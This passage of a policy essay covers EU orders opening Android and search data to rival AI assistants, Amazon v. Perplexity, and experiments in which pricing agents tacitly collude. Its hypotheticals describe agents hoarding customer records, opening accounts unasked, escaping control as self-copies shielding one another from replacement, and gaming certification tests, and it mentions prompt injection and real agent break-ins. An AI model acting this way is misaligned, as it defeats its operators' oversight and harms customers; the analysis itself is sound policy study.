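Judge Brinkema refused to make Google sell its ad exchange and instead ordered it to connect with rivals' products. Such interoperability is milder than a break-up because the company keeps everything it owns but can no longer use one product to shut out competitors of another.

Two decisions in 2026 opened platforms to outside AI agents. In July the European Commission told Google to let rival assistants use the inner workings of Android phones. In August a US appeals court refused to let Amazon use an anti-hacking law to keep a shopping agent off its website. Both decisions help competition, but they are harder to judge for anyone worried about the furniture retailer's hoarding agent, because a platform that locks out competitors' agents also locks out agents whose goals nobody endorsed.

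### What Google has to open

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 sets standing duties for "gatekeepers", the largest platforms through which businesses reach their customers. Article 6(7) requires gatekeepers to give outside companies free access to the operating-system features that their own services use. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, the economist Scott Morton (2026) prefers this approach to antitrust suits, which can take a decade to produce a remedy. She adds that most people carry one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them.

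Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (Alphabet is Google's parent company). On those phones, Google keeps many of the most useful features almost entirely for its own assistant, Gemini. The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 lists eleven features that Google must open to rivals. For five of them, Google may admit only certified assistants.

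| What the assistant needs | Open to any assistant the user allows | Google may require certification |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to call it | Long press on the home button; a spoken wake word that works with the screen off | |
| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; suggestions based on the user's situation |
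| The ability to act | | Tasks that apps offer to assistants, such as sending a message; operating other apps through their screens; changing system settings |
| Computing resources | Google's on-device AI models; the assistant's own on-device models; running in the background | |

The most powerful feature lets the assistant operate apps through their screens. It opens an app in a separate virtual window and imitates a person using it. For example, it can read a shopping list in one app and order the items in a supermarket's app while the user does something else. All three features for acting on the user's behalf are in the certified group, which is sensible. Access to the live microphone and camera is not, though an agent that hoards information could do a lot of harm by listening.

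Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. It has four weeks to assess each application. Google must open the features with the next major version of Android, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

### Search data, and Google's appeal

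On the same day the Commission adopted a second decision, on Google's search data. Google already had to share this data with other search engines, but its first offer left out 90% to 100% of unique queries, according to the search-data part of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. From January 2027 Google must provide anonymised records of what people searched for, saw and clicked. AI chatbots that can search the web qualify to receive them.

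A recipient must have at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and keep the data apart from everything else it holds. It may not use the data to train general-purpose AI models or to profile consumers. An independent auditor checks each recipient before it gets any data, again within six months, and then every year. These duties bind companies, but a chatbot company could break them unknowingly if one of its agents copied the records elsewhere, as the retailer's agent did. An annual audit might find the copy many months later.

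Both decisions are binding, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) notes that proceedings of this type carry no fines. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* reports that Google has challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court on privacy and security grounds. Google filed the Android case, T-639/26, on 28 September and asked the court to annul the decision in full or in part, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Google argues that Android is already open to other services and that users would not know about or consent to the sharing of search data (Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026)). Challenging a Commission decision in the General Court does not by itself suspend it, so Google's deadlines still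 stand.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

In the American case, a company put its agent on the platform without the platform's permission. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet, which includes an agent, the Assistant, that can carry out tasks on websites, such as finding and buying a product. Amazon had told Perplexity before the release that its AI products were not welcome in the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026). Perplexity went ahead, and declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant.

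Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute, and a similar California law. It had a precedent in its favour in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform may revoke an outsider's access even if users have willingly given the outsider their passwords (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). On 9 March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The judge reasoned that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity's access, and that Amazon customers' permission made no difference.

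At the appeal hearing, one judge said that the 1986 statute was "not really built" to consider AI and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Stockopedia, reposting a Reuters report).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges took "whoever" to mean a person. They called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). So either Perplexity or the customer had to be accessing Amazon's computers.

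The judges treated the customer, rather than Perplexity, as the one accessing Amazon because of how the product works. When a customer asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the customer's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. All requests to Amazon come from the customer's computer, not from Perplexity's servers. In *Power Ventures*, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to appear on Facebook. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for using an AI browser.

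The Ninth Circuit considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including the possibility that Perplexity's Assistant would not pick the best price (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). The court wrote that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026)).

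On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case now continues in the district court. The appeal judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under these two statutes, so Amazon could still win on other grounds.

### An agent that strays from its user's wishes

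The ruling depends on the user being in charge. The judges wrote that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on the user's direction and on instructions from Perplexity's servers, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). An agent pursuing a goal nobody endorsed may still depend on those servers, but it is no longer following the user's direction.

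Suppose a customer asks such an agent to buy a lamp, and the agent also opens a second Amazon account in the customer's name in case it needs one later. On a strict reading, nobody has broken the anti-hacking statute, because the customer did not intentionally open the account, the agent is not a person, and the company that made the agent never contacted Amazon's computers and would have forbidden the account if asked.

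The judges did not have to consider this. They wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. Cooley's lawyers note that the result might change if an agent had more autonomy, if the company controlled it more closely, or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. A straying agent has more autonomy because the company has less control over it, so it would meet the first condition but not the second.

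A plaintiff would probably do better to emphasise the servers, which sent the instructions that opened the second account, whatever the company's staff wanted. California's statute covers people who cause access as well as those who access a computer themselves. The judges rejected that argument on Amazon's facts, but in that case the customer had asked for the visit. A negligence claim may be simpler, because it depends on whether the company took reasonable care and does not require intent.

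The law professor Eric Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each provider does to help its users, and to treat a provider that crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line" as the one acting. He thinks this will lead to inconsistent rulings and expensive defences. The Perplexity ruling would help OpenAI much less in the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI's agents were not acting for a customer or working through a customer's computer.

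### The case for letting platforms say no

Amazon has commercial reasons to keep agents out. A shopper who sends an agent doesn't look at sponsored products, and the agent may compare prices elsewhere. Scott Morton likewise thinks Google is repeating its conduct in search by reserving phone features for Gemini. Critics of surveillance capitalism have good reason to dislike the power to exclude agents, since it keeps people where the platform can watch them.

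But it also acts on supply. A platform that refuses automated visitors does not need to know who profits from a visit or who could be ordered to pay for the damage. If Amazon could have recognised and blocked the Assistant, the block would have worked whether the Assistant was serving Perplexity, a customer, a thief or nobody. Protecting its own sales would have given Amazon enough reason to maintain the block, even if it had no interest in AI safety.

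I would not rely on that motive for safety, because a platform excludes agents that threaten its revenue, and these are not necessarily the dangerous ones. It may block a harmless price-comparison agent and allow a reckless one that places a lot of orders. A platform also won't exclude its own agent. Gemini already has the access that rivals are asking for, so if it developed a goal nobody endorsed, Google's power to exclude outsiders would not help.

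Exclusion can also shut out people who might detect such problems. In a brief in the Amazon case, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, argued that anti-hacking law should not bar journalists and researchers from studying platforms with automated tools, which they often do through accounts that users lend them. Such outsiders could be the first to notice that a platform's own agent was misbehaving.

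### Security objections and the certification reply

Google warned on the day of the Android decision that giving outside apps such deep permissions would bypass safety guardrails and risk a security catastrophe (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Apple (2026) had made this argument at more length in May, in its response to the Commission's draft. Apple has an obvious interest, because the same law covers the iPhone.

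Apple mainly argues that AI assistants do not behave predictably. The risks it lists include indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message and the assistant obeys them, and unauthorised autonomous actions, which need no attacker. Apple also argues that users cannot meaningfully manage many overlapping permissions, and that only the operating system can enforce limits across every app. It proposes that outside assistants send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would carry out the authorised ones. That would put another AI agent, made by the gatekeeper, in charge of what competing assistants can do.

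Scott Morton replies that users are asking for assistants that can read their emails and check their bank balances, and that a platform can set standards for the companies that provide them. She thinks the privacy argument for keeping rivals out fails if both safeguards are in place. She and Apple were discussing the same draft. The final decision added the certification scheme, which moved it towards Apple's position, though Apple had wanted more.

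User permission is a weak safeguard against an assistant pursuing goals nobody endorsed. A person who lets an assistant operate their apps is agreeing only to the tasks they have in mind. Permission limits what the assistant can reach, and users can withdraw it, but they will do so only if they notice a problem.

Certification could do more, since an expert can test an assistant in ways that a phone owner cannot. According to *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on the competition blog of the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, the conditions may require an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and its developer to show that it keeps up with new vulnerabilities and monitors the assistant's resilience. The article criticises these conditions as too vague for the Commission to check. The conditions also seem better suited to catching weak defences than unwanted aims.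 Anthropic took months to find out that its own models had broken into real systems, so a four-week assessment by an outsider could easily miss an agent that hoards only when it is due for replacement.

Google's power to act after certification is probably more valuable. Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant from the restricted features if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause users immediate harm. It can do this without establishing why the assistant misbehaved or who gained from it, so the power keeps most of the protection that exclusion would give.

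Google can suspend assistants that compete with its own. It also approves the independent bodies that help with certification, and it can revoke certificates. *Keeping the Gate* points out that the Commission, in an earlier decision about Apple, refused to let a gatekeeper choose who benefits from interoperability. It considers the change a step backwards, but accepts that the Commission may regard AI agents as riskier than the headphones and watches covered by the Apple decision.

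Certification and suspension therefore answer the security critics only in part. They can replace a monopolist's blanket refusal, and they are better targeted, because Google can reject an assistant only after it fails a stated test. They would be a more convincing answer if someone other than Google made the final decision and if Gemini had to pass the same tests.

### The retailer's agent on someone else's platform

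Suppose the furniture retailer also sells through a large online marketplace, and its customer-service agent logs in to the retailer's seller account there to change addresses and issue refunds. The agent hoards the marketplace's customer records along with the retailer's own.

While the agent is still inside the firm, the marketplace can also stop it by withdrawing the seller account's access, even if nobody at the retailer has looked at the storage bill. Anti-hacking law would add little, because the agent is allowed to see the records, which it needs for its work. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), as Ropes & Gray explains, the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter areas that are off limits to them, but not when they misuse information they may see. The marketplace would have to rely on its contract with the retailer, and the Ninth Circuit expressly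 left Amazon free to control access through its terms of service.

The second switch matters most once the agent is out of control and the retailer can no longer stop its copies. The marketplace can still cancel the credentials the copies use, which immediately cuts off every copy that depends on them. A certification scheme that tied each copy to a registered agent would make this easier. The copies could avoid being blocked by posing as ordinary shoppers, as the Assistant did when it visited Amazon without a distinguishing label. Even a perfect block would only keep them out of the marketplace, and they would still be running on the cloud provider's computers.

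An ownerless agent has nobody to apply for a certificate on its behalf, so compulsory certification excludes it from the start. This is an advantage over remedies that require someone to find a defendant first. An ordinary website offers much less protection, because an agent that can rent computers under invented names can probably open shopping accounts under them too. The marketplace can close those accounts without knowing who is behind them, but it has to recognise them first. Certification has a similar weakness, because an ownerless agent could steal a certified assistant's credentials.

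## Pricing agents that collude without being told to

In several experiments, AI agents told only to earn money for separate, competing sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level without exchanging messages. Break-ups and open platforms both add sellers to a market, and such experiments let researchers test whether more sellers bring lower prices, as competition lawyers expect.

### How rivals can share a monopoly without agreeing

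In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement. The classic case is two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road. Each can see the other's prices and knows the other would match a cut within the hour, so neither cuts.

A textbook model shows when this can last. Suppose the furniture retailer and one rival sell an identical sofa at the monopoly price and together earn €10,000 a month, or €5,000 each. If one shop cuts its price by a euro, it wins every customer and takes the whole €10,000 that month. The other shop then retaliates, the price falls to cost, and neither earns anything from then on.

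Whether the cut pays depends on how much a seller values future profit. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on next month's profit compared with this month's. Keeping the price high is worth 5,000 + 5,000δ + 5,000δ² + …, which sums to 5,000/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth 10,000. The two are equal when δ is 0.5, so a seller that gives next month's profit at least half the weight of this month's keeps the price high.

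If N identical sellers share a monopoly profit of π, each compares (π/N)/(1 − δ) with π. Collusion therefore holds when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. It rises because each new seller shrinks everyone's share, while the profit from undercutting stays the same.

The condition does not depend on intent, an agreement or an owner, so it applies to a program as much as to a shopkeeper, as long as the program responds to profit. But it covers only whether a high price can last once sellers have reached it. Sellers who cannot talk also have to find the same high price out of many possible ones, and economists used to think this made tacit collusion rare.

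### From learning programs to language models

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs started by trying prices at random and tracked what each price had earned in each situation. They learned to charge more than the competitive price and to answer a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. Tran and Yu found the same behaviour in their tests of such programs in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026). One period after a program was forced to cut its price, its rival cut its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first program lost money on the move.

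Few shops would let a program price at random while it learned, but language models start with some information about selling. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer showed in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that agents built on GPT-4 also kept prices high when their only instruction was to maximise profit. There is some evidence from real markets too. Assad and colleagues (2024) found that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins only where all local competitors had adopted them.

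### What happens as more sellers join

The most useful experiment on numbers is by Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They gave each seller an agent built on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. In every round the agent received its production cost, its own past prices, sales and profits, and its rivals' past prices, but not the formula that turned prices into sales. Its prompt set δ at 0.95, which makes a seller very patient. They treated prices as settled when they stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds in a row, and stopped each run then or after 1,000 rounds. They ran each set-up ten times.

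With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price about $1.92. Two patient agents settled at $1.80 on average, 22% above the competitive price, and they did so in every run. Two agents told to care only about the current round settled at $1.47.

| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price | Competitive price for this many sellers | Above that price | Rounds until prices settled |
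|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% | not within 1,000 |

Keppo and colleagues compare every market with the two-seller competitive price, which gives the 22%, 36%, 11% and 3% in the third column. But a competitive price normally falls as sellers join, so the fourth and fifth columns show the comparison recalculated from the paper's demand formula, assuming its other settings stayed the same. By this measure, five sellers were still charging about 15% above the competitive price, compared with 3% in the third column. Their prices never settled, so this may reflect poor pricing rather than collusion.

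Going from two sellers to three raised the price to $2.00, almost exactly what a single owner of all three products would charge under the same formula. Prices came down only with the fourth seller, which is surprising for anyone who wants to break companies up.

With a patience of 0.95, the textbook condition for collusion holds for up to twenty sellers, but collusion was already weakening at four. The agents apparently found it harder to agree on a price than to keep from undercutting it. With three sellers, they wrote confidently about matching competitors, while with five they wrote at length about their worries over price wars.

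Some differences between the agents also lowered prices. When one of two agents could not see its rival's past prices, the average price was only 7% above the competitive level. In a typical run, the agent without the data stayed at $1.60 and did not respond to its rival's attempts to lead the price up, and the rival then undercut it at $1.55. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one gave an average price 10% above the competitive level. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one left the average at 21% above. The pair took more than twice as long to reach that price, but the larger model ended up setting it and the smaller one followed. If two shops use bigger and smaller versions of the same kind of model, the difference in size therefore gives little protection against collusion, and even models from different companies tend to make similar errors.

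Keppo and colleagues call collusion between agents fragile, but it persisted in their check with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini. Two patient agents charged 57% above the competitive price. Hiding one agent's data lowered the markup only to 42%, and making one agent short-sighted lowered it to 36%. They ran each set-up just five times, so the exact figures may shift, but if stronger models collude more and differences between agents matter less, collusion may not stay fragile.

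### Telling the agents not to collude

If a shop tells its pricing agent not to collude, the agent may still charge more than the competitive price. *Position* (Riemer and colleagues, 2026), which argues for compulsory testing of pricing agents, reports an experiment with pairs of agents running a small DeepSeek model. Each pair played 300 rounds, starting near the competitive price of $1.47. Agents told to maximise profit charged $1.67 on average, while those also told to avoid "both intentional and tacit collusion" charged $1.90.

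This seems to be mostly bad pricing by a weak model that had too much to handle, rather than defiance. The agents given the instruction earned less, capturing 19% of the extra profit available to a perfect cartel, compared with 44% for agents without it. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge this and call the result worse for customers and sellers alike. When they gave the same instruction to GPT-5.4, the average price dropped from $1.55 to $1.47, exactly the competitive level. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, two patient GPT-5-mini agents told to avoid collusion charged only $1.04 for something that cost them $1.

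These results suggest that stronger models obey, but a third experiment provides evidence against this. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used markets in which two firms choose how much to make of two products. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each making mainly one product and facing little competition in it. The researchers ran six pairings of commercial models, including pairs from different companies, 90 times under each set of rules. Without a ban, 50% of the runs ended in severe market division. With a ban written in the prompt, 44.4% did, a difference small enough to be chance. For pairs of GPT-5-mini agents, the ban made the average result worse.

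The same model therefore obeyed in a pricing game but not in a quantity game. This may be because an agent told not to fix prices can more easily recognise a violation in a price rise than in a decision to make less of one product, but nobody has tested that explanation.

Enforcement worked much better than the ban. In a third version of the market, a separate program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division, issued warnings, and then imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit. Severe market division fell to 5.6% of runs. To deter collusion, a fine has to be large enough that, multiplied by the chance of being caught, it exceeds what collusion earns. Riemer and colleagues also tested fines, using a second copy of their model as an enforcer instructed to fine as little as possible. The fines took about 4% of profit, and prices barely changed.

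### High prices without a cartel

Tran and Yu object that most of these experiments measure prices, which cannot show whether the agents are colluding. In the textbook model of collusion, sellers keep prices high because each expects the others to punish a price cut. If agents would not punish a cut, their prices are high for some other reason.

To test whether pricing agents punish a rival's price cut, Tran and Yu copied a market while it was running, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's reaction with what happened in the original. Of the nine language-model agents they tested, all working from a prompt alone, only GPT-5.2 punished a cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Qwen3-32B also followed cuts more closely than a seller concerned with its current profit would, but it did the same when only the current round counted,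 so Tran and Yu did not treat this as punishment. Several other models seem to have fixed on numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount by ten, which left the market itself unchanged, and tested six open models, one of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In six of these seven set-ups, the agents changed how far they priced above the competitive level.

One experiment did produce a real cartel that nobody intended. A small model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match each cut. When two copies of the trained model competed, they charged about the monopoly price, and each fully matched the other's cuts. In four of nine training runs, this made a 10% cut unprofitable. Two shops that rent the same agent would be in a similar position. The effect was weak, though, and cuts of 5% or less were still profitable.

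Customers overpay whether agents keep prices high through punishment or by misreading the market, but the choice of remedy depends on the cause. Adding sellers undermines a cartel that depends on punishment, though it may do little about agents that misread the market. The falling prices in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues could have either explanation.

Agents' written reasoning does not settle whether they are colluding either. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses, and open models mentioned them in up to 16%, though none of the open models retaliated. Riemer and colleagues found the reverse, a change in pricing that judges did not detect from the reasoning. They moved a small model's average price from $1.49 to $1.77 by adjusting its internal activity, but an AI judge that read the model's reasoning put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout.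 A panel of seven judges did no better at tracking the change.

### Why the law looks for an agreement

Pricing agents that collude without being told to are awkward for antitrust law, which depends on evidence of what the sellers had in mind. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers a "contract, combination ... or conspiracy", and EU law also requires an agreement or concerted practice between companies. Under *Twombly*, parallel behaviour alone does not support a Section 1 claim. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as not in itself unlawful.

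There are sensible reasons for the law to tolerate tacit collusion. A judge who punished a petrol station for responding to the price posted across the road would have to tell it what to charge instead. Riemer and colleagues add that legislators and courts could tolerate tacit collusion because people find it difficult and rarely keep it up. They think agents remove this second reason, so the law should stop applying to machines a rule made for people.

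A shop may lawfully watch its rivals and respond, so one could argue that buying software to do this should be lawful too. Riemer and colleagues answer that the law has only tolerated this behaviour, not endorsed it. Their answer would be persuasive if agents reliably kept prices high in real markets. So far the evidence comes mainly from small simulations, and the results change with the model, the prompt and the number of sellers.

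Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that nobody can sue an AI system, and that a user's general instruction to it reveals little about the user's intent. They propose that courts look at how the system behaves, treat its pursuit of a goal as a stand-in for intent, and then trace the fault back to the developer, operator or user. One of their five case studies is an algorithmic cartel. Their proposal would help a court identify who is responsible, but two shops whose agents never communicated would still have made no agreement.

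### RealPage

The best-known American case about pricing software involved something closer to an agreement. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their leases and that the software used this information to recommend higher rents. Renters also sued RealPage and dozens of landlords.

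In the autumn of 2026, a federal judge in Tennessee gave final approval to about $360 million in settlements with renters, according to Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals*. The settlements cover people who rented homes between October 2018 and November 2025 in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling companies also agreed to change their business practices, but they deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right.

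RealPage's separate settlement with the Justice Department, proposed in November 2025, bars its software from using competitors' private information when it recommends a rent. Any private data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least a year old. A monitor checks compliance.

Other cases continue. Several states have told a federal court in North Carolina that the Justice Department's deal does not resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the city's suit (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*). A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) said the renters' settlement was "not the final word necessarily". That seems right, because a settlement leaves open whether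 landlords who share an algorithm have agreed on anything.

The landlords had at least signed up to the same service and given it their data, which the plaintiffs could cite as evidence. Plaintiffs would lack that evidence against two furniture shops that rent pricing agents from different suppliers and read each other's websites.

The RealPage remedy cuts off information that the software needs. Keppo and colleagues see their unequal-data experiment as support for it, and it partly is. But they withheld data from only one of the two agents, and the stronger model they tested still charged 42% above the competitive price. A court can also keep landlords' lease records apart because they are private, whereas a furniture shop has to show its prices to customers, so any competitor's agent can read them.

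### California's statute and a licence to set prices

AB 325, a 2025 amendment to California's antitrust law, took effect in January 2026. It forbids businesses to use or distribute a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy in restraint of trade, or to coerce others into adopting the price the algorithm recommends. The amendment also makes it easier to sue, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent behaviour. But a plaintiff who relies on the conspiracy rule still has to prove a conspiracy to win, so the rule would probably not cover agents that arrived separately at the same high price.

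Riemer and colleagues want to drop the search for agreement. Under their proposal, a company could let a reasoning agent make market decisions only after the agent passed a behavioural test. Testers would place it in simulated markets against copies of itself and against other sellers, some competitive and some collusive. They would grade the resulting prices and profits and ignore the agent's explanations. An agent would also fail for pricing irrationally, which would rule out the small DeepSeek model that charged customers more and still earned less. A certificate would apply to one fixed prompt, and any change to the agent's instructions or training would void it.

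This resembles the certification that Google may require of Android assistants and, like that certification, does not require proof of anyone's intent. The main objection, which Riemer and colleagues raise themselves, is that an agent might recognise the test, price competitively while it lasted and collude afterwards, as Volkswagen's cars reduced their emissions only when they detected a laboratory test. Keeping the test scenarios secret would help. Examining the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test might also help, though this is still a research method.

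A more practical difficulty with certification is that the competitive price is known only in a simulation. In a real market nobody knows exactly how demand responds to price, so a regulator could certify an agent and still be unable to tell whether it was overcharging. Certification also works best for an agent inside a firm, because the firm has to submit the agent.

### Agents that want the same thing

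Tacit collusion only partly fits the definition of an unendorsed goal. If the furniture retailer's pricing agent starts matching its rival's high prices against clear instructions, the retailer may sincerely object. But the retailer also earns more, and if it finds out and leaves the agent running, it has endorsed the goal. A court that made the retailer repay the overcharge would remove its reason to ignore the collusion. The same order would recover nothing in the case of the customer-service agent that hoards records, because the hoarding earns the retailer nothing.

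Fines on the agents themselves have the same limit. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, fines changed the agents' conduct because they reduced the profit the agents had been told to pursue. An agent that wants to avoid being replaced would care about a fine only if the money affected that risk.

Increasing the number of sellers is the more interesting remedy to carry over to other AI agents, because experiments support it, at least from the fourth seller onwards. It may fail for them, though the argument for this comes from the textbook model and no experiment has tested it. More sellers break collusion because each keeps its own profit and so can gain by undercutting the others. If every agent instead valued the group's total profit, keeping the price high would be worth π/(1 − δ) to each of them and undercutting would be worth π, so no agent that cared at all about the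 future would undercut. The condition no longer depends on N, so a thousand agents would collude as easily as two.

Copies of the hoarding agent could be in that position. If each copy's goal is for some copy to stay in service, none gains by exposing another, and additional copies only improve the odds that one survives. Competition authorities often break cartels by promising immunity to the first member that confesses. This works on companies because each would rather save itself, but it offers nothing to a copy whose goal is still met if it is switched off and the others keep running.

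Agents that run the same model do not necessarily share an aim. The sellers in Keppo and colleagues' experiment ran the same model, but each was told to maximise its own shop's profit, and five of them could not sustain a price together. Agents that each wanted to keep their own job would likewise become rivals if only one job existed. The Hugging Face break-in offers some evidence both ways, since some of OpenAI's agents adopted one another's goals while others noticed and declined to join in.

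The retailer could try to discourage collusion by running a second agent scored only on finding permissions and stored records that the first agent did not need. Protecting the first agent would then lower the second one's score. This might work while the retailer can still switch both agents off and as long as the second agent really pursues the score. Once the hoarding copies run on accounts the retailer does not control, it can no longer choose what they are rewarded for.

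## Zuboff's ban on trading predictions of behaviour

Breaking up companies, opening platforms and adding sellers would all leave it legal to collect data about people and sell predictions of what they will do. Zuboff wants to outlaw that business with two bans. One would end a source of revenue, and the other would cut off the supply of personal data behind the predictions. The furniture retailer's hoarding agent earns nobody any revenue, so the supply ban looks more promising, but only if agents need personal data to do harm.

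### What Zuboff would outlaw

In her Guardian essay Zuboff asks lawmakers to outlaw "the secret theft of private experience" at the front end of the business and markets in human futures at the back end. Later in 2019 she told a conference in Paris that governments should ban these markets as they banned the trade in organs, babies and slaves. She named online advertising as the first of them to succeed globally, as Hackett reported in *Harvard Economist Calls for Outlaw of Online Advertising Markets* (2019). The back-end ban would therefore end most of Google's and Meta's revenue. She also wants legal protection for collective action, because lawmakers will need organised citizens behind them.

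In *Caveat Usor* Zuboff turns the front-end ban into a right of people and communities to decide whether any part of their lives becomes data, before a company collects anything. A company could not scan a passer-by's face, or own or sell anything it computed from the scan. She contrasts two smart homes. In 2000 computer scientists designed the Aware Home, which had sensors throughout but kept all the information on wearable computers that the occupants controlled. In 2017 researchers in London found that the buyer of one Nest thermostat, a Google product, would need to review nearly 1,000 contracts. The front-end ban would allow the Aware Home and probably outlaw the Nest home.

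Zuboff calls privacy law and antitrust law critical but not adequate. Privacy law, in her view, mostly sets terms for data that companies already hold. She compares this to negotiating how many hours a seven-year-old may work in a factory, and rejects data ownership for the same reason. Her view of privacy law is a little unfair to the GDPR, the EU's general privacy law, which requires a company to have a legal ground before it collects personal data. But a click on "agree" can be that ground, and hardly anyone can have read the thermostat's contracts.

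As for antitrust, she expects a break-up, which Doctorow favours, to open the field to new companies in the same business.

### From data to prediction to sale

Suppose a woman looks at lamps on a furniture retailer's website. Code on the page sends an advertising company a record of which lamps she looked at and for how long. The company combines this with its other data about her, finds a pattern that often comes before a house move, and estimates how likely she is to click on an advertisement for a removal firm. When she opens a news site that evening, a removal firm outbids other advertisers for the space beside the article because of that estimate. The advertising company keeps part of the payment and spends some of it on collecting more data.

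The front-end ban breaks this chain at the first step, because the code could send data about her only with her consent. The back-end ban breaks it at the auction. The advertising company might still know that she was moving, but nobody could buy the estimate, so the company would earn nothing to cover the cost of collecting the data.

But the back-end ban would not stop the retailer from working out for itself which customers would pay more for a sofa and charging them more, because the retailer would not be selling a prediction. Only the front-end ban could prevent this, and only if the customers had not agreed to the data collection.

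### The nearest European laws

The EU has not adopted either ban, but its Digital Services Act blocks the sale of predictions in two situations. Online platforms may not show ads based on profiling to users they know, with reasonable certainty, to be minors, and they may not show anyone ads based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. Both rules have applied to all but small platforms since February 2024. In June 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their LinkedIn groups, after the European Commission asked whether this could reveal sensitive data.

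These rules apply to advertisements, which the Act defines as information that someone pays a platform to promote. An agent that steers a fifteen-year-old in pursuit of a goal nobody endorsed has not shown her an advertisement, because nobody paid for the promotion. The rules are fairly easy to enforce against companies, since a regulator does not have to prove that the platform intended harm or that the user suffered any. They cover only platforms that publish other people's content, so they do not apply to a shop that sells its own furniture on its own website.

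The AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, which has applied since February 2025, does not depend on payment. It prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The distortion must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". A companion rule covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly sales.

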